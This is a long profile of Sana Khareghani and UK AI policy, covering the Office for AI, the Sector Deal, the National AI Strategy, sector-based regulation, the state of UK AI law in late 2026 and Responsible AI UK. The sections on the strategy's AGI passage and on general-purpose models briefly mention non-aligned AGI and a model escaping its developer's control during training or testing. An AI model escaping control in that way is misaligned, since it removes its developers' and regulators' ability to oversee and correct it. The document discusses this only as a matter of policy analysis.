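# Sana Khareghani on UK AI strategy, from the Office for AI onward

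## Running the Office for AI, 2018 to 2021

Sana Khareghani is a computer scientist and former civil servant who was the first head of the Office for AI, the UK government's unit for AI policy. The government appointed her in May 2018. She was still in post in September 2021, the month ministers published the UK's National AI Strategy. She has since held a professorship at King's College London and taken a job in the AI infrastructure industry.

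Before government she worked mostly in business. *Sana Khareghani*, her speaker page for the London technology festival CogX, lists a degree in computer science, an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and jobs as a software engineer in large companies and start-ups. She then became a management consultant, advising senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. When the Office for AI hired her, Research Professional News reported that her first tasks were to draw up an implementation plan for each section of the AI Sector Deal, a new agreement between government and industry on money, skills and data, and to decide how to measure progress on each.

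### How the office worked

The Office for AI came out of an October 2017 review in which Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who was running AI at Facebook by the following spring, recommended ways to grow the British AI industry. A month later the government's Industrial Strategy made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". In April 2018 the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) published the *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal*, which provided for three new bodies. The Office for AI would implement the deal. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts, would oversee the work and advise government. A Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on the ethical use of data and AI.

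BEIS shared the office with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that the two departments advertised early in 2018 for a "deputy director, head of office for AI" at £65,000 to £80,000. Deputy director is the most junior grade of the senior civil service, and CogX also gives Khareghani that title. Two directors, one grade up, had the Office for AI in their job titles too: Gila Sacks at DCMS and Rannia Leontaridi at BEIS. The programme in Westminster eForum's *The UK's artificial intelligence sector* (2019) lists them, not Khareghani, as speaking on the deal's progress at a seminar in November 2019. She almost certainly answered to both. People used the titles loosely, though, and CogX's *Dr. Rannia Leontaridi OBE, FRSA* calls Leontaridi both co-director and head of the office. Khareghani also had a deputy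 head, Iarla Kilbane-Dawe. OECD's *Iarla Kilbane-Dawe* gives his brief as international policy, the AI Council and engagement.

Her leaving date is less certain. The AI Council (2021) listed her among the officials at its meeting on 9 September 2021. For the meeting on 27 September 2022, the AI Council (2022) listed the office's deputy head, by then Jill Carman, but not Khareghani. She probably left between the two meetings, though her absence from one meeting is weak evidence. A later head, Sam Cannicott, held the same grade of deputy director, according to the OECD's *Sam Cannicott*.

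The Council, which was supposed to oversee the office, was slow to start. BEIS had scheduled its first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but the government did not name the members until 16 May 2019, in *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*. Tabitha Goldstaub, who also ran CogX, became chair. The other 21 members included Hall, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and executives from Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado. The Council first met formally on 9 September 2019, when the office was about 16 months old, with Khareghani, Sacks and Leontaridi present (AI Council, 2019).

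Under the deal, the office was to report regularly to the Council and face "challenge sessions" with ministers. For more than a year there was no Council, which left only ministers and the Industrial Strategy team to check the office's work. Once the Council began meeting, the office served as its secretariat, so it supplied the information the Council relied on to oversee it. In August 2020 the science minister, Amanda Solloway, sent the House of Lords a long progress letter that makes the Council's role sound more modest. Solloway (2020) calls it a "non-statutory expert committee" that advises government and supports the growth of AI. The Council had agreed its priorities and attracted around 500 responses from people in the field who wanted to take part, but several of its working groups stopped when Covid arrived.

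The AI Council became busier. A minister, John Whittingdale, attended its September 2020 meeting (AI Council, 2020), and in January 2021 the Council published a roadmap for AI policy. By its May 2021 meeting, members had been leading round tables intended to advise the Office for AI (AI Council, 2021). Khareghani attended both meetings. The Council last met in June 2023.

Readers cannot treat these government documents as Khareghani's personal views, even where her office must have supplied the facts, because serving British officials speak in public for ministers and routinely draft what ministers sign. Solloway signed the letter to the Lords. The press release on the Council's membership quotes two ministers, Goldstaub, Hall and a trade association, but not Khareghani, whose office had helped to assemble the Council. Her media appearances were also official business. In March 2021 she appeared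 as head of the Office for AI, alongside Goldstaub, on The Data Lab's *All things AI* (2021), a podcast from a Scottish centre of expertise in data. Scottish AI Alliance's *Let's chat about AI Podcast* presented the same conversation as a prelude to the launch of Scotland's own AI strategy on 22 March.

### Where the £1 billion came from

Khareghani's later biographies cite a large investment during her time in office. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* credits her with leading the team to "invest £1billion in the UK AI ecosystem". That figure almost certainly comes from the Sector Deal and needs some explanation.

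BEIS put the package at "up to £0.95bn", made up of up to £603m in newly allocated money from government, industry and universities and up to £342m from existing budgets. A further £250m for connected and autonomous vehicles was separate. The press release of the same day, UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), roughly splits the new money into almost £300m of private investment and more than £300m of new government funding for AI research. The package was therefore very roughly one third private money, one third new public money and one third money already budgeted. If the existing budgets were all public, which BEIS does not specify, the public share was about £650m, roughly half of it new.

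The rounding began at once. The same press release has "almost £1 billion" in one line and "a £1 billion deal" in another.

As for the period, BEIS gave none for the total. The parts ran on different clocks: four years for a £21m expansion of Tech City UK, a body that supported technology start-ups, and until 2025 for the target on PhD places. It is therefore impossible to turn the £950m into an annual rate or to compare it fairly with another country's programme. The larger research commitments were these:

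- £300m from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder in the field, for data science and AI
- £83m from EPSRC for 159 grants in AI technologies
- £42m from EPSRC for the Alan Turing Institute
- £93m for robotics and AI in extreme environments such as nuclear sites and space, with £69m from industry beside it
- £100m for doctoral training, with an estimated £60m from industry

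The items on the document's full list do not add up to £950m, because BEIS also listed more than £1bn for 5G and fibre broadband and a £2.5bn investment fund for growing companies of every kind, neither of which can be part of that total. The new investments in the press release also include £35m that Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm, planned to put into British start-ups. This was a private investment plan rather than a grant, and the office had no say over which companies would get the money.

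Ministers announced the deal on 26 April 2018, and Khareghani became the office's first head the following month, so she cannot have negotiated it in that role. Her job was to deliver it, and "leading the team" is fair if it means that. It would be wrong to take the phrase to mean that she raised £1 billion or that her office spent it. Most of the public money went through research councils and other funders. The government's closing account, *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), repeats the phrase "near £1 billion" and lists sums by programme, but gives no total for what had been spent by then. It also includes items that were not in the 2018 text, such as a £210m computing centre in north-west England, with £38m of that from IBM.

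In City AM's *Has the government's £1bn artificial intelligence sector deal made any difference?* (2019), Jeremy Silver, chief executive of the Digital Catapult, answered yes, pointing out that British AI start-ups had raised nearly £1.3bn in 2018. This is weak evidence, because Silver's organisation was a partner in the deal and the deal had been running for only eight months of 2018. The government's own progress report, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), points to a trend that was well under way before the deal, with venture capital investment in British AI rising almost sixfold over five years. The deal may have helped, but investment totals cannot show that without an estimate of what investors would have done anyway.

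### Skills and diversity

The deal's promises on skills were the easiest to measure. BEIS undertook to build towards 200 extra doctoral studentships a year by 2020–21 and to support at least 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025. Industry would pay for a new kind of master's degree that included an internship, starting with 200 students a year. The deal promised only to assess whether there was a role for conversion courses, which take graduates from other subjects into AI.

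The government did roughly what it had promised on doctorates. In February 2019 it announced 16 centres for doctoral training, which teach PhD students in groups around a shared theme, with up to £100m and 1,000 new PhDs over five years. It also set up Turing AI Fellowships, eventually worth £46m, to attract and keep senior researchers.

The industry master's fell short of the 200 places a year in the deal, at least at first. Students began in October 2019, with sponsors including DeepMind, Cisco, BAE Systems and Accenture, and Solloway's letter gives the number of new places as "over 70". The letter also describes a wider growth in master's courses, "spearheaded" by these partnerships, but gives no figure for it.

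Conversion courses, by contrast, grew from a vague idea into the largest of the teaching schemes. The government put in £13.5m for 2,500 places, starting in September 2020. Of these, 1,000 came with scholarships for students from underrepresented backgrounds, paid from a £10m fund, an average of £10,000 each. The courses were open to people without a science degree, which was sensible if the aim was to change who works in AI as well as how many do, because a scheme that recruits only from computer science will draw in the same kinds of people who already study it.

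Khareghani's office ran almost none of this directly. The Office for Students, the regulator of English universities, held the competition for the conversion courses. The Institute of Coding, a consortium of universities and employers, delivered the industry master's, and EPSRC handled the doctoral centres. Solloway describes the Office for AI's role as coordinating, which included working with the national research funder on skills and talent and helping to find the partnerships between employers and universities. This makes it difficult to separate the office's contribution from everybody else's. The figures count places on offer, but do not show how many students finished, how many got jobs in AI, or whether the workforce became more diverse.

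The record on diversity is thin. The AI Council's working group on skills and diversity had only identified "potential avenues", in December 2019, when the pandemic interrupted its work. The only figure on who benefited in the government's 2021 account is that women had founded 44 per cent of the 32 firms in the second year of a growth programme for AI companies. Two thirds of those firms were outside London.

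Khareghani herself sits on the board of Technovation, which Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* describes as a non-profit that brings under-represented girls into technology and AI. The biographies do not date the appointment, so it may have begun after she left government. It is still better evidence of what she personally cares about than any scholarship scheme, because no minister asked her to do it.

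### Guidance for public bodies

The office's second strand of work was telling the rest of government how to use AI, and it played a larger part in producing the results. It commissioned the Government Digital Service, the team behind the government's websites and digital standards, to review how far public bodies had adopted AI. The consultancy Faculty took part, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, joined the AI Council in May 2019. That year the office and the Government Digital Service published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*.

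The ethical part came from the Alan Turing Institute. David Leslie wrote it, as the chair noted when Leslie gave evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* has three layers: broad values for a team to reflect on before it starts a project, practical principles for design and use, and a governance process meant to put both into effect at each stage. Leslie told the committee that even choosing what a system should predict is a human decision, and that people should examine every such choice from the first moment of design. On that view, a public body must be able to show who decided what and why to be accountable, even if it publishes its code.

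Solloway's letter calls this the world's first public-sector guidance on responsible AI and reports that the government distributed it to data science agencies around the world. More useful evidence comes from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which is outside the departments and advises the prime minister on ethical standards. It put the guide's values and principles at the centre of its review of AI in government and wanted the guide "promoted extensively". That may be both praise and a sign that too few officials knew about the guide.

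Procurement guidelines followed in June 2020. They came from an agreement that the digital secretary signed with the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2018. The Office for AI sent an official to the Forum's centre in San Francisco to work on a common draft, tested it with the business department, and then adapted it for British use. The reasoning was that government is a large customer, so if departments asked the right questions when buying AI, suppliers would have a reason to design products with those questions in mind, without a new law. The office also planned an online marketplace to go with the guidelines, though in Solloway's letter the office only "suggests" that suppliers should have to meet ethical standards to take part. By May 2021 a purchasing system for AI services was running.

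All of this was guidance, with no legal force of its own. Its success depends on whether officials followed it, but the evidence in the government's accounts is about publication, endorsement and distribution. The most concrete example of use in Solloway's letter is the Ministry of Justice's work with the Turing Institute to adapt the ethics guide to criminal justice, which was still under way in August 2020.

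### Data trusts and the Global Partnership on AI

One part of the Sector Deal, the "data trust", was properly tested, and the results were partly negative. Data trusts had been Hall and Pesenti's main recommendation. Organisations that hold data would hand decisions about its use to an independent steward, who would be legally bound to act for an agreed purpose. This would let companies and public bodies pool data for AI without any one of them controlling it. In early 2019 the Office for AI and the innovation agency Innovate UK funded three pilots with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and public services in the London borough of Greenwich.

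The pilots showed plenty of demand for something like a data trust, but trust law was unsuitable for setting one up, according to the legal work. A company or a set of contracts could impose the same duties on the steward, and more complicated arrangements were more likely to need a company. The pilots also covered only the planning stage, so they could not show whether a working trust would make useful data available. Even so, they are probably the best example of how the office might have worked in other areas, by testing a popular idea on a small scale and publishing the unfavourable results.

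The office's international work consisted mostly of joining or arranging partnerships. It facilitated three memorandums of understanding between the Turing Institute and Japanese research institutes. The UK also became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020, in which governments work with outside experts on the responsible development of AI. Senior British experts from industry and academia sat on all four of its working groups, which covered data governance, responsible AI, the commercialisation of AI and the future of work. The government's 2021 account lists the membership and the appointments themselves as achievements, which is limited evidence for judging a body less than a year old. Kilbane-Dawe was responsible for international work within the office. Khareghani's biographies do not mention the partnership, but they do list one international post, as co-chair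 of an OECD taskforce on AI compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI needs).

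## The National AI Strategy and the design of UK AI regulation

The Sector Deal gave the Office for AI programmes to deliver but no plan for what should come after them. In January 2021 the UK AI Council asked for one in its *AI Roadmap*, which contains 16 recommendations drawn from its members and more than 100 other experts. The Council's central request was for a national strategy with public funding for a decade or more.

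Eight months later ministers published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) and credited the Council with a central role in gathering the evidence for it. The Council and the government probably influenced each other, since Khareghani's office served as the Council's secretariat.

| The Council's recommendation | The strategy's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. More public investment in AI research | A National AI Research and Innovation Programme |
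| 2. A truly national Alan Turing Institute | The institute as hub of a national research network |
| 3. "Moonshot" research programmes | AI within the government's Innovation Missions; an open list of AI challenges |
| 4. A ten-year skills programme | Existing fellowships, PhDs, master's and conversion courses continue |
| 5. Diversity, with regular measurement | Existing schemes continue |
| 6. AI literacy for everyone | Support for school computing, careers advice and short adult courses |
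| 7. Better access to data | A policy framework on data availability |
| 8. Leadership on data governance | A consultation on data protection law |
| 9. Public scrutiny of automated decisions | A transparency standard for algorithms in government |
| 10. A clear position among AI nations | Work on global standards; joint research with the US |
| 11. Confident business buyers | A programme for sectors that use little AI |
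| 12. Support for start-ups | Reviews of finance for growing firms and of compute |
| 13. Better public-sector use of AI | Purchasing rules and training for buyers |
| 14. AI for net zero | AI within net-zero missions |
| 15. AI for defence and security | A defence AI strategy and a Defence AI Centre |
| 16. AI for health | A national strategy for AI in health and social care |

Ministers therefore took up all 16 recommendations in some form. They fell furthest short of the Council's requests on scale. The Council thought demand justified five to ten times as many graduate places as the 2017 Hall-Pesenti review had proposed, but the strategy mostly continues existing courses. On diversity, ministers could at least point to the conversion courses, where more than 40 per cent of the first year's roughly 1,200 students were women.

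Ministers also did not adopt the Council's most demanding suggestion on governance, a Public Interest Data Bill. The bill would have included transparency about automated decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and the ability to enforce sanctions. The strategy's action on algorithmic transparency covers only part of the bill's transparency element, applies only to government, and has no equivalent of the sanctions.

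The strategy sorts its commitments under three pillars:

- **Investing in the long-term needs of the AI ecosystem**: the research programme, new visa routes for skilled workers and founders, and a review of how much compute the UK needs.
- **Ensuring AI benefits all sectors and regions**: the health and defence strategies, and research into why some businesses adopt AI and others do not.
- **Governing AI effectively**: a white paper on regulation, a trial of an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on technical standards, and a roadmap for AI assurance, meaning the audits and certificates that let outsiders check a system.

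Ministers set deadlines of three or six months for many of the actions. They promised the white paper for early 2022 and published it in March 2023.

### The passage on AGI

In the third pillar, ministers also wrote, unusually for a government document of 2021, that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, and "non-aligned" means its aims do not match human ones.

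The sentence is on page 60, at the start of the pillar's last part. On page 17, the government more cautiously says its "first focus" is on existing AI systems, although ministers add that they should take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

Under the last two of the pillar's ten actions, the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks, and to check how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy's opening summary adds a six-month target for setting up "horizon scanning" on AI safety. These measures put no duty on AI developers and committed the government to learning more, which was sensible in 2021 but less than the sentence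 on page 60 might suggest.

People concerned about AGI welcomed the passage at the time. In online discussion, they quoted its action points and praised the government for explicitly including AGI safety and catastrophic risk in its agenda. They were a small and sympathetic audience, so their reaction is weak evidence of how AI researchers in general read it.

It is unclear who wrote the passage or pressed for it. The Council's 16 recommendations do not mention AGI, so the idea probably came from somewhere else. Two cabinet ministers, Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, signed the foreword, and the Office for AI published the document. Khareghani, as head of the Office, almost certainly saw the text before publication, but there is no public evidence that she drafted the passage or argued for it. When she later wrote about this period under her own name, she did not mention AGI.

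### Khareghani's case for context-specific regulation

That account appeared in June 2024 in the journal of the Foundation for Science and Technology, a British charity that hosts debates on science policy. Khareghani had left government by then and could speak for herself, although a former head of the office is likely to be kind to her own team's work. Khareghani (2024), in *How the UK set out to regulate AI*, builds the case in steps:

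1. Firms will not adopt AI without clear rules, because nobody wants to be the person who made a change "without the regulator on their side". She gives the example of finance, where firms needed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which they could try out new products under supervision.
2. The UK already has regulators who are expert in their own areas, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for medical products.
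3. Those regulators, and the office's other advisers, led her team to a context-specific approach, in which the rules depend on where somebody uses AI.
4. The rules should also be risk-based, coherent (simple, clear and predictable), and proportionate and adaptable.
5. Regulators need to coordinate, so that everybody knows where one remit ends and the next begins, and so that they can help each other.

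The first step of her argument is too strong as stated, since many British firms have adopted AI without any AI law. It is more plausible that unclear rules hold back cautious firms, especially in sectors like health and finance, where a firm can lose its licence over a mistake. Even then, the argument supports clear rules of any kind, including a single AI law, so the case for context-specific rules depends on her second step.

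The government had already settled on sector regulators in 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage. In the 2021 strategy, ministers promised to test this position against two alternatives: removing existing rules that got in the way of innovation, or adding principles that applied across all sectors. The conversations Khareghani describes therefore refined an existing policy more than they produced a new one. Sector regulators ultimately stayed in charge, with a set of common principles to guide them.

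Khareghani's outline very closely matches the July 2022 policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The paper has the same features as her third and fourth steps, and she lists its six principles in the same order: safety, technical security, transparency, fairness, responsibility and routes to redress. The March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has five principles because it merged those on safety and security. She describes her team's work as the outline for the white paper, and the policy paper is probably the closest published version of that outline. She writes that she had left government before the white paper came out.

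Two details in the article need correcting. The risk-based part of the approach only loosely resembles the EU's AI Act, to which Khareghani compares it. The EU wrote categories of risk into law and attached duties to each, whereas the white paper left regulators to judge the risk of each use. Khareghani also writes that the "Digital Regulation Coordination Forum", whose correct name is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, was created with the new approach in mind. The forum was a useful model for coordination, but it did not come out of the office's framework. The ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. In September 2021, before the white paper existed, ministers described it in the strategy as "recently formed".

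### How the principles apply to a medical tool

Suppose that a hospital wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible lung cancer. Under the white paper, no AI regulator would examine it. The MHRA would treat it as a medical device, the ICO would oversee the use of patient data, and the Care Quality Commission would inspect the hospital. Each would be expected to have the same five principles in mind:

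- **Safety, security and robustness**: the manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the software finds tumours reliably, including on scanners other than those it learned from. Somebody also has to monitor its error rate after installation.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability**: the radiologist should know what the software can and cannot detect, and should be able to see which part of the image led to the warning.
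- **Fairness**: if the software misses more cancers in women or in patients from one ethnic group, the hospital may be providing a worse service to them, which could breach equality law.
- **Accountability and governance**: the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist need to settle in advance who answers for which decision.
- **Contestability and redress**: a patient whose cancer the software missed needs a way to find out that the hospital used it, to complain and to claim compensation.

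The approach suits this case because the MHRA already knows how to judge clinical evidence, and a new AI regulator would have had to hire the same experts. Most of the legal force comes from older law on medical devices, data protection, equality and negligence, and the principles mainly encourage regulators to apply that law to AI consistently. Coordination is harder because neither the MHRA nor the Care Quality Commission belongs to the forum that Khareghani uses as her example.

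### Gaps, powers and general-purpose models

The approach works less well for software that ranks job applicants, because recruitment has no regulator of its own. The ICO can act on misuse of data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act on discrimination, but employers can buy the product without approval from either.

Ministers had foreseen problems of this kind in the 2021 strategy, which listed contradictory rules between sectors, overlapping remits, and issues that might "fall between the gaps". They also defended the sector approach, arguing that most harms from AI are versions of older harms, that one law could never cover the detail of every use, and that regulators can respond faster than the government can agree a regime for all sectors. These are good reasons to avoid one detailed law for everything, but much weaker reasons to avoid a short law that sets minimum duties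 and makes some body responsible for the gaps.

The gaps remained in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulation and some people unable to get redress. The committee had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It also found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In the X-ray case, that could leave a hospital liable for a fault that only the developer could have found. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator but added that no country yet had a suitable approach.

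Critics of the white paper also objected that it gave regulators no new powers. Ministers asked regulators to apply the five principles under existing law, and expected to add a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period. Ministers replied that AI was changing quickly and that rigid early rules could do harm. This was a fair argument in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, but it justified only a delay. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10m to build their AI skills, but it has still not created the duty.

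General-purpose models are the hardest case for the approach. Someone can use the same model to summarise medical notes, write software or plan a cyber attack, so under regulation by use each regulator oversees only some of the model's uses and nobody oversees the model itself. One answer is that harm usually happens in a particular use, where an existing regulator can deal with it. That works reasonably well for a bad medical summary, but not for a model that gets out of its developer's control during training or internal testing, before any sector uses it.

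The government partly accepted this objection. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it wrote that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules. Meanwhile it relied on the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 and since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test new models. The institute has expertise but depends on goodwill for access to models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that by October 2026 ministers had spent weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. Narayan also told Parliament that Britain could not rely only on the companies to assess the risks.

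A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a stronger conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The government has no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no adequate power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also noted that any British law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models outside UK jurisdiction. It therefore recommended both domestic legislation and an international convention.

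Khareghani's 2024 conclusion allowed for this. She wrote that the UK had started with applications and the EU and the US had started elsewhere, and that the answer would probably be "somewhere in the middle". She did not say what rules, if any, she would apply to the models themselves.

### UK AI law in late 2026

As of early December 2026 the UK has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Existing law on data protection, equality, consumer protection and individual sectors still applies to AI, as it did when Khareghani ran the Office for AI.

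In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. In 2025 ministers delayed the planned AI bill for at least a year to prepare a broader one, according to Tech Monitor. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill, according to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026). It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, as Figueiredo explained in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026). These tests would be similar to the sandboxes that Khareghani praised, but the bill would only loosen rules for particular trials and would not set any for AI in general.

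The closest thing to binding rules on advanced AI may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill was in the House of Lords in October. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen it against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. Later that month an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), described a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Parliament passes such a clause, it will fill at least part of the gap in powers over general-purpose models.

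Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in summer 2026, has prioritised an international agreement on AI. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records him telling senior MPs on 30 November that humans must remain in control of AI, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check their work. He wants other governments to agree on these principles during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He also accepted that the cyber bill does not fully address AI's wider problems. Ten days earlier, the government had responded to the human rights committee's call for a new law and regulator by stressing the role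 of existing specialist regulators. It has set no timetable for an AI bill.

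## Responsible AI and the 2023 statement on extreme risk

By October 2023 Khareghani held two new posts. She was Professor of Practice in AI at King's College London, a title universities give to people known for professional work rather than academic research. She was also policy lead of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme led from the University of Southampton. The programme lists her as a trustee of the Institute for the Future of Work.

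"Responsible AI" here means AI designed and used with attention to fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects. People in this field mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as bias in hiring software. In the same month, though, Khareghani signed a statement warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

### What Responsible AI UK funds

The programme began in May 2023 with £31m, according to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, said in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* that it would last four years. Later accounts, including Khareghani's biography, give £35m. The difference is probably the £4m that the University of Southampton (2024) reported for projects on responsible AI in specific settings. King's received £5m of the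 original sum, according to the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024) gives three figures for how much the programme had handed out by the end of its first year: £14.6m in one place, "over £15m" in the chief executive's foreword and "over £17m" in the introduction. These totals may count different things. By any of them, the programme had committed between two fifths and half of its £35m. It had received more than 370 applications and was funding 23 projects.

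Three "keystone" projects shared £10.5m. One of them, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI in policing and the courts. If facial recognition software gives a probable match for a suspect, the police may understand that the match is uncertain, but a prosecutor, jury or probation officer who sees it later may treat it as fact. Marion Oswald, who leads the project, thinks a miscarriage of justice is "only a matter of time". Her team is writing a checklist for police forces and collecting studies of mock trials that test how uncertain AI evidence affects a case. Another keystone project develops ways for people outside the AI industry to help audit systems for harm. It is worth £3.5m, according to the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

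Khareghani chairs the programme's group for public engagement, outreach and policy, one of five groups that run its work. The group's priorities for 2024–25 were to explain the projects' findings to policymakers, coordinate public events and inform national surveys of attitudes to AI. She also leads a working group on AI, law and governance, made up of legal researchers and people who support regulators. The short statement beside her name in Responsible AI UK's report describes the working group as asking "some of the hard questions" about regulation, but does not include a position on what the rules should be.

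In October 2025 Khareghani and Wendy Hall chaired the first meeting of the programme's International Ambassadors Council, with participants from China, Australia, the United States and India. According to Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025), the themes included links with national AI safety institutes and rules that work together across borders without being identical. In a signed comment on the launch, she described responsible AI as "all encompassing, end-to-end". A definition that broad helps bring together people from different fields, but it is less useful as a standard because it is hard to say what would fail to meet it.

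By August 2025 the programme's researchers had recorded 157 publications and 36 cases of influence on policy. They enter these results themselves, so the figures are better evidence of activity than of effect. The programme also answered government consultations on copyright, a management tool for companies that use AI, and human rights. Responsible AI UK credits all three responses to people other than Khareghani. Her job was mostly to bring people together and pass on their findings, so the responses are poor evidence of her own opinions.

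### "AI for Everybody"

Khareghani set out her own view of responsible AI in "AI for Everybody", an essay in *Reimagining AI Futures*, a King's series of videos and blog posts. The essay is undated, but she probably wrote it in 2023. She writes that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had learned to outperform other machines at tasks like composition "in a matter of months".

Khareghani begins with a line from the film *Jurassic Park* about scientists who were too busy asking whether they could do something to ask whether they should. She argues that developers should ask, "Does the world need this?" before designing a model. The question works better for a narrow product, whose developers can name the problem and check whether the product solves it, than for a general-purpose model, whose developers cannot foresee most of its uses. She also doesn't explain who should answer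 the question when the developer would profit from answering yes.

Her main example is software that sorts job applications. If a company mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on its records will favor applicants who resemble those men. Deleting each applicant's sex from the data is not enough, because other details, such as a career break or the name of a school, partly reveal it. Khareghani therefore wants developers to take "active steps" to correct the bias, since their software will reproduce it even if they add no new bias.

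She does not specify the steps. A developer could check whether the software shortlists equally qualified men and women equally often, but would first have to decide who counts as equally qualified, and the old records may be wrong about that. Britain has no recruitment regulator, so a lot depends on whether developers and employers choose to do this work.

Khareghani then argues in the essay that AI will bring large benefits only if many people use it, and that they will use it only if they understand it, believe it is safe and find that it helps with problems they actually have. She thinks that government, industry and AI experts have explained the technology badly and have not involved civil society enough. She also treats responsibility as a condition for growth in her 2024 article on regulation, where she argues that clear rules give companies the confidence to adopt AI.

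This is partly right. People often use products they distrust, especially if the products are free or an employer requires them. Confidence probably matters more where people can easily refuse, as when a hospital asks patients to share their records for research.

Her argument about global inequality is stronger. Many people in poorer countries have little access to the digital platforms that generate training data, and their governments have more urgent things to pay for than AI. Developers therefore design and train systems without them, and AI ends up solving "the problems of the few rather than the many". Better data may fix a system that works badly for people missing from its data. But more data won't help if nobody thinks of the system a community most needs, which may happen when no one from that community is designing systems.

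Some of Responsible AI UK's work addresses these problems. Its Amplify project helps speakers of minority languages build their own speech recognition, and the team launched its toolkit in Guwahati, India. A July 2025 white paper, written with partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America, criticises copying AI rules directly from rich countries to poorer ones.

Khareghani also argues that a model's environmental impact should be proportionate to the problem it solves. On this view, a hospital that only needs to sort letters by department should not use an enormous model if a small one does the job. She proposes no limit on model size, and a very large model could be justified if the problem were important enough. But she gives no method for weighing environmental impact against the importance of the problem, and without one a developer can usually claim that the benefits justify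 the energy used.

Khareghani says universities, government and industry share responsibility for all this. She credits industry with leading the way in sharing data and computing power. Because technologists move faster than regulators, she wants companies to keep asking themselves ethical questions. She supports regulation in general terms, but her essay does not propose compulsory audits or powers to shut down a system, and it does not mention existential risk.

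### The IDAIS-Oxford statement

The statement she signed is much more demanding. It came out of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The group published its statement on 31 October, the day before the UK government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park.

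Khareghani is one of 19 signatories listed in the original release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which also gives her posts at King's and Responsible AI UK and her former job in government. According to the release, the people at the meeting produced the statement, so she was almost certainly there.

She does not seem to have taken part in the later dialogues. FAR AI, a non-profit that helped to organise the first meeting, marks her as a signatory for Oxford but not for Beijing or Venice, both in 2024. It marks only one person for the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025, although many more attended, so the lack of a mark doesn't show that she was absent. But Khareghani is not among the Shanghai participants it names either, so she probably wasn't there.

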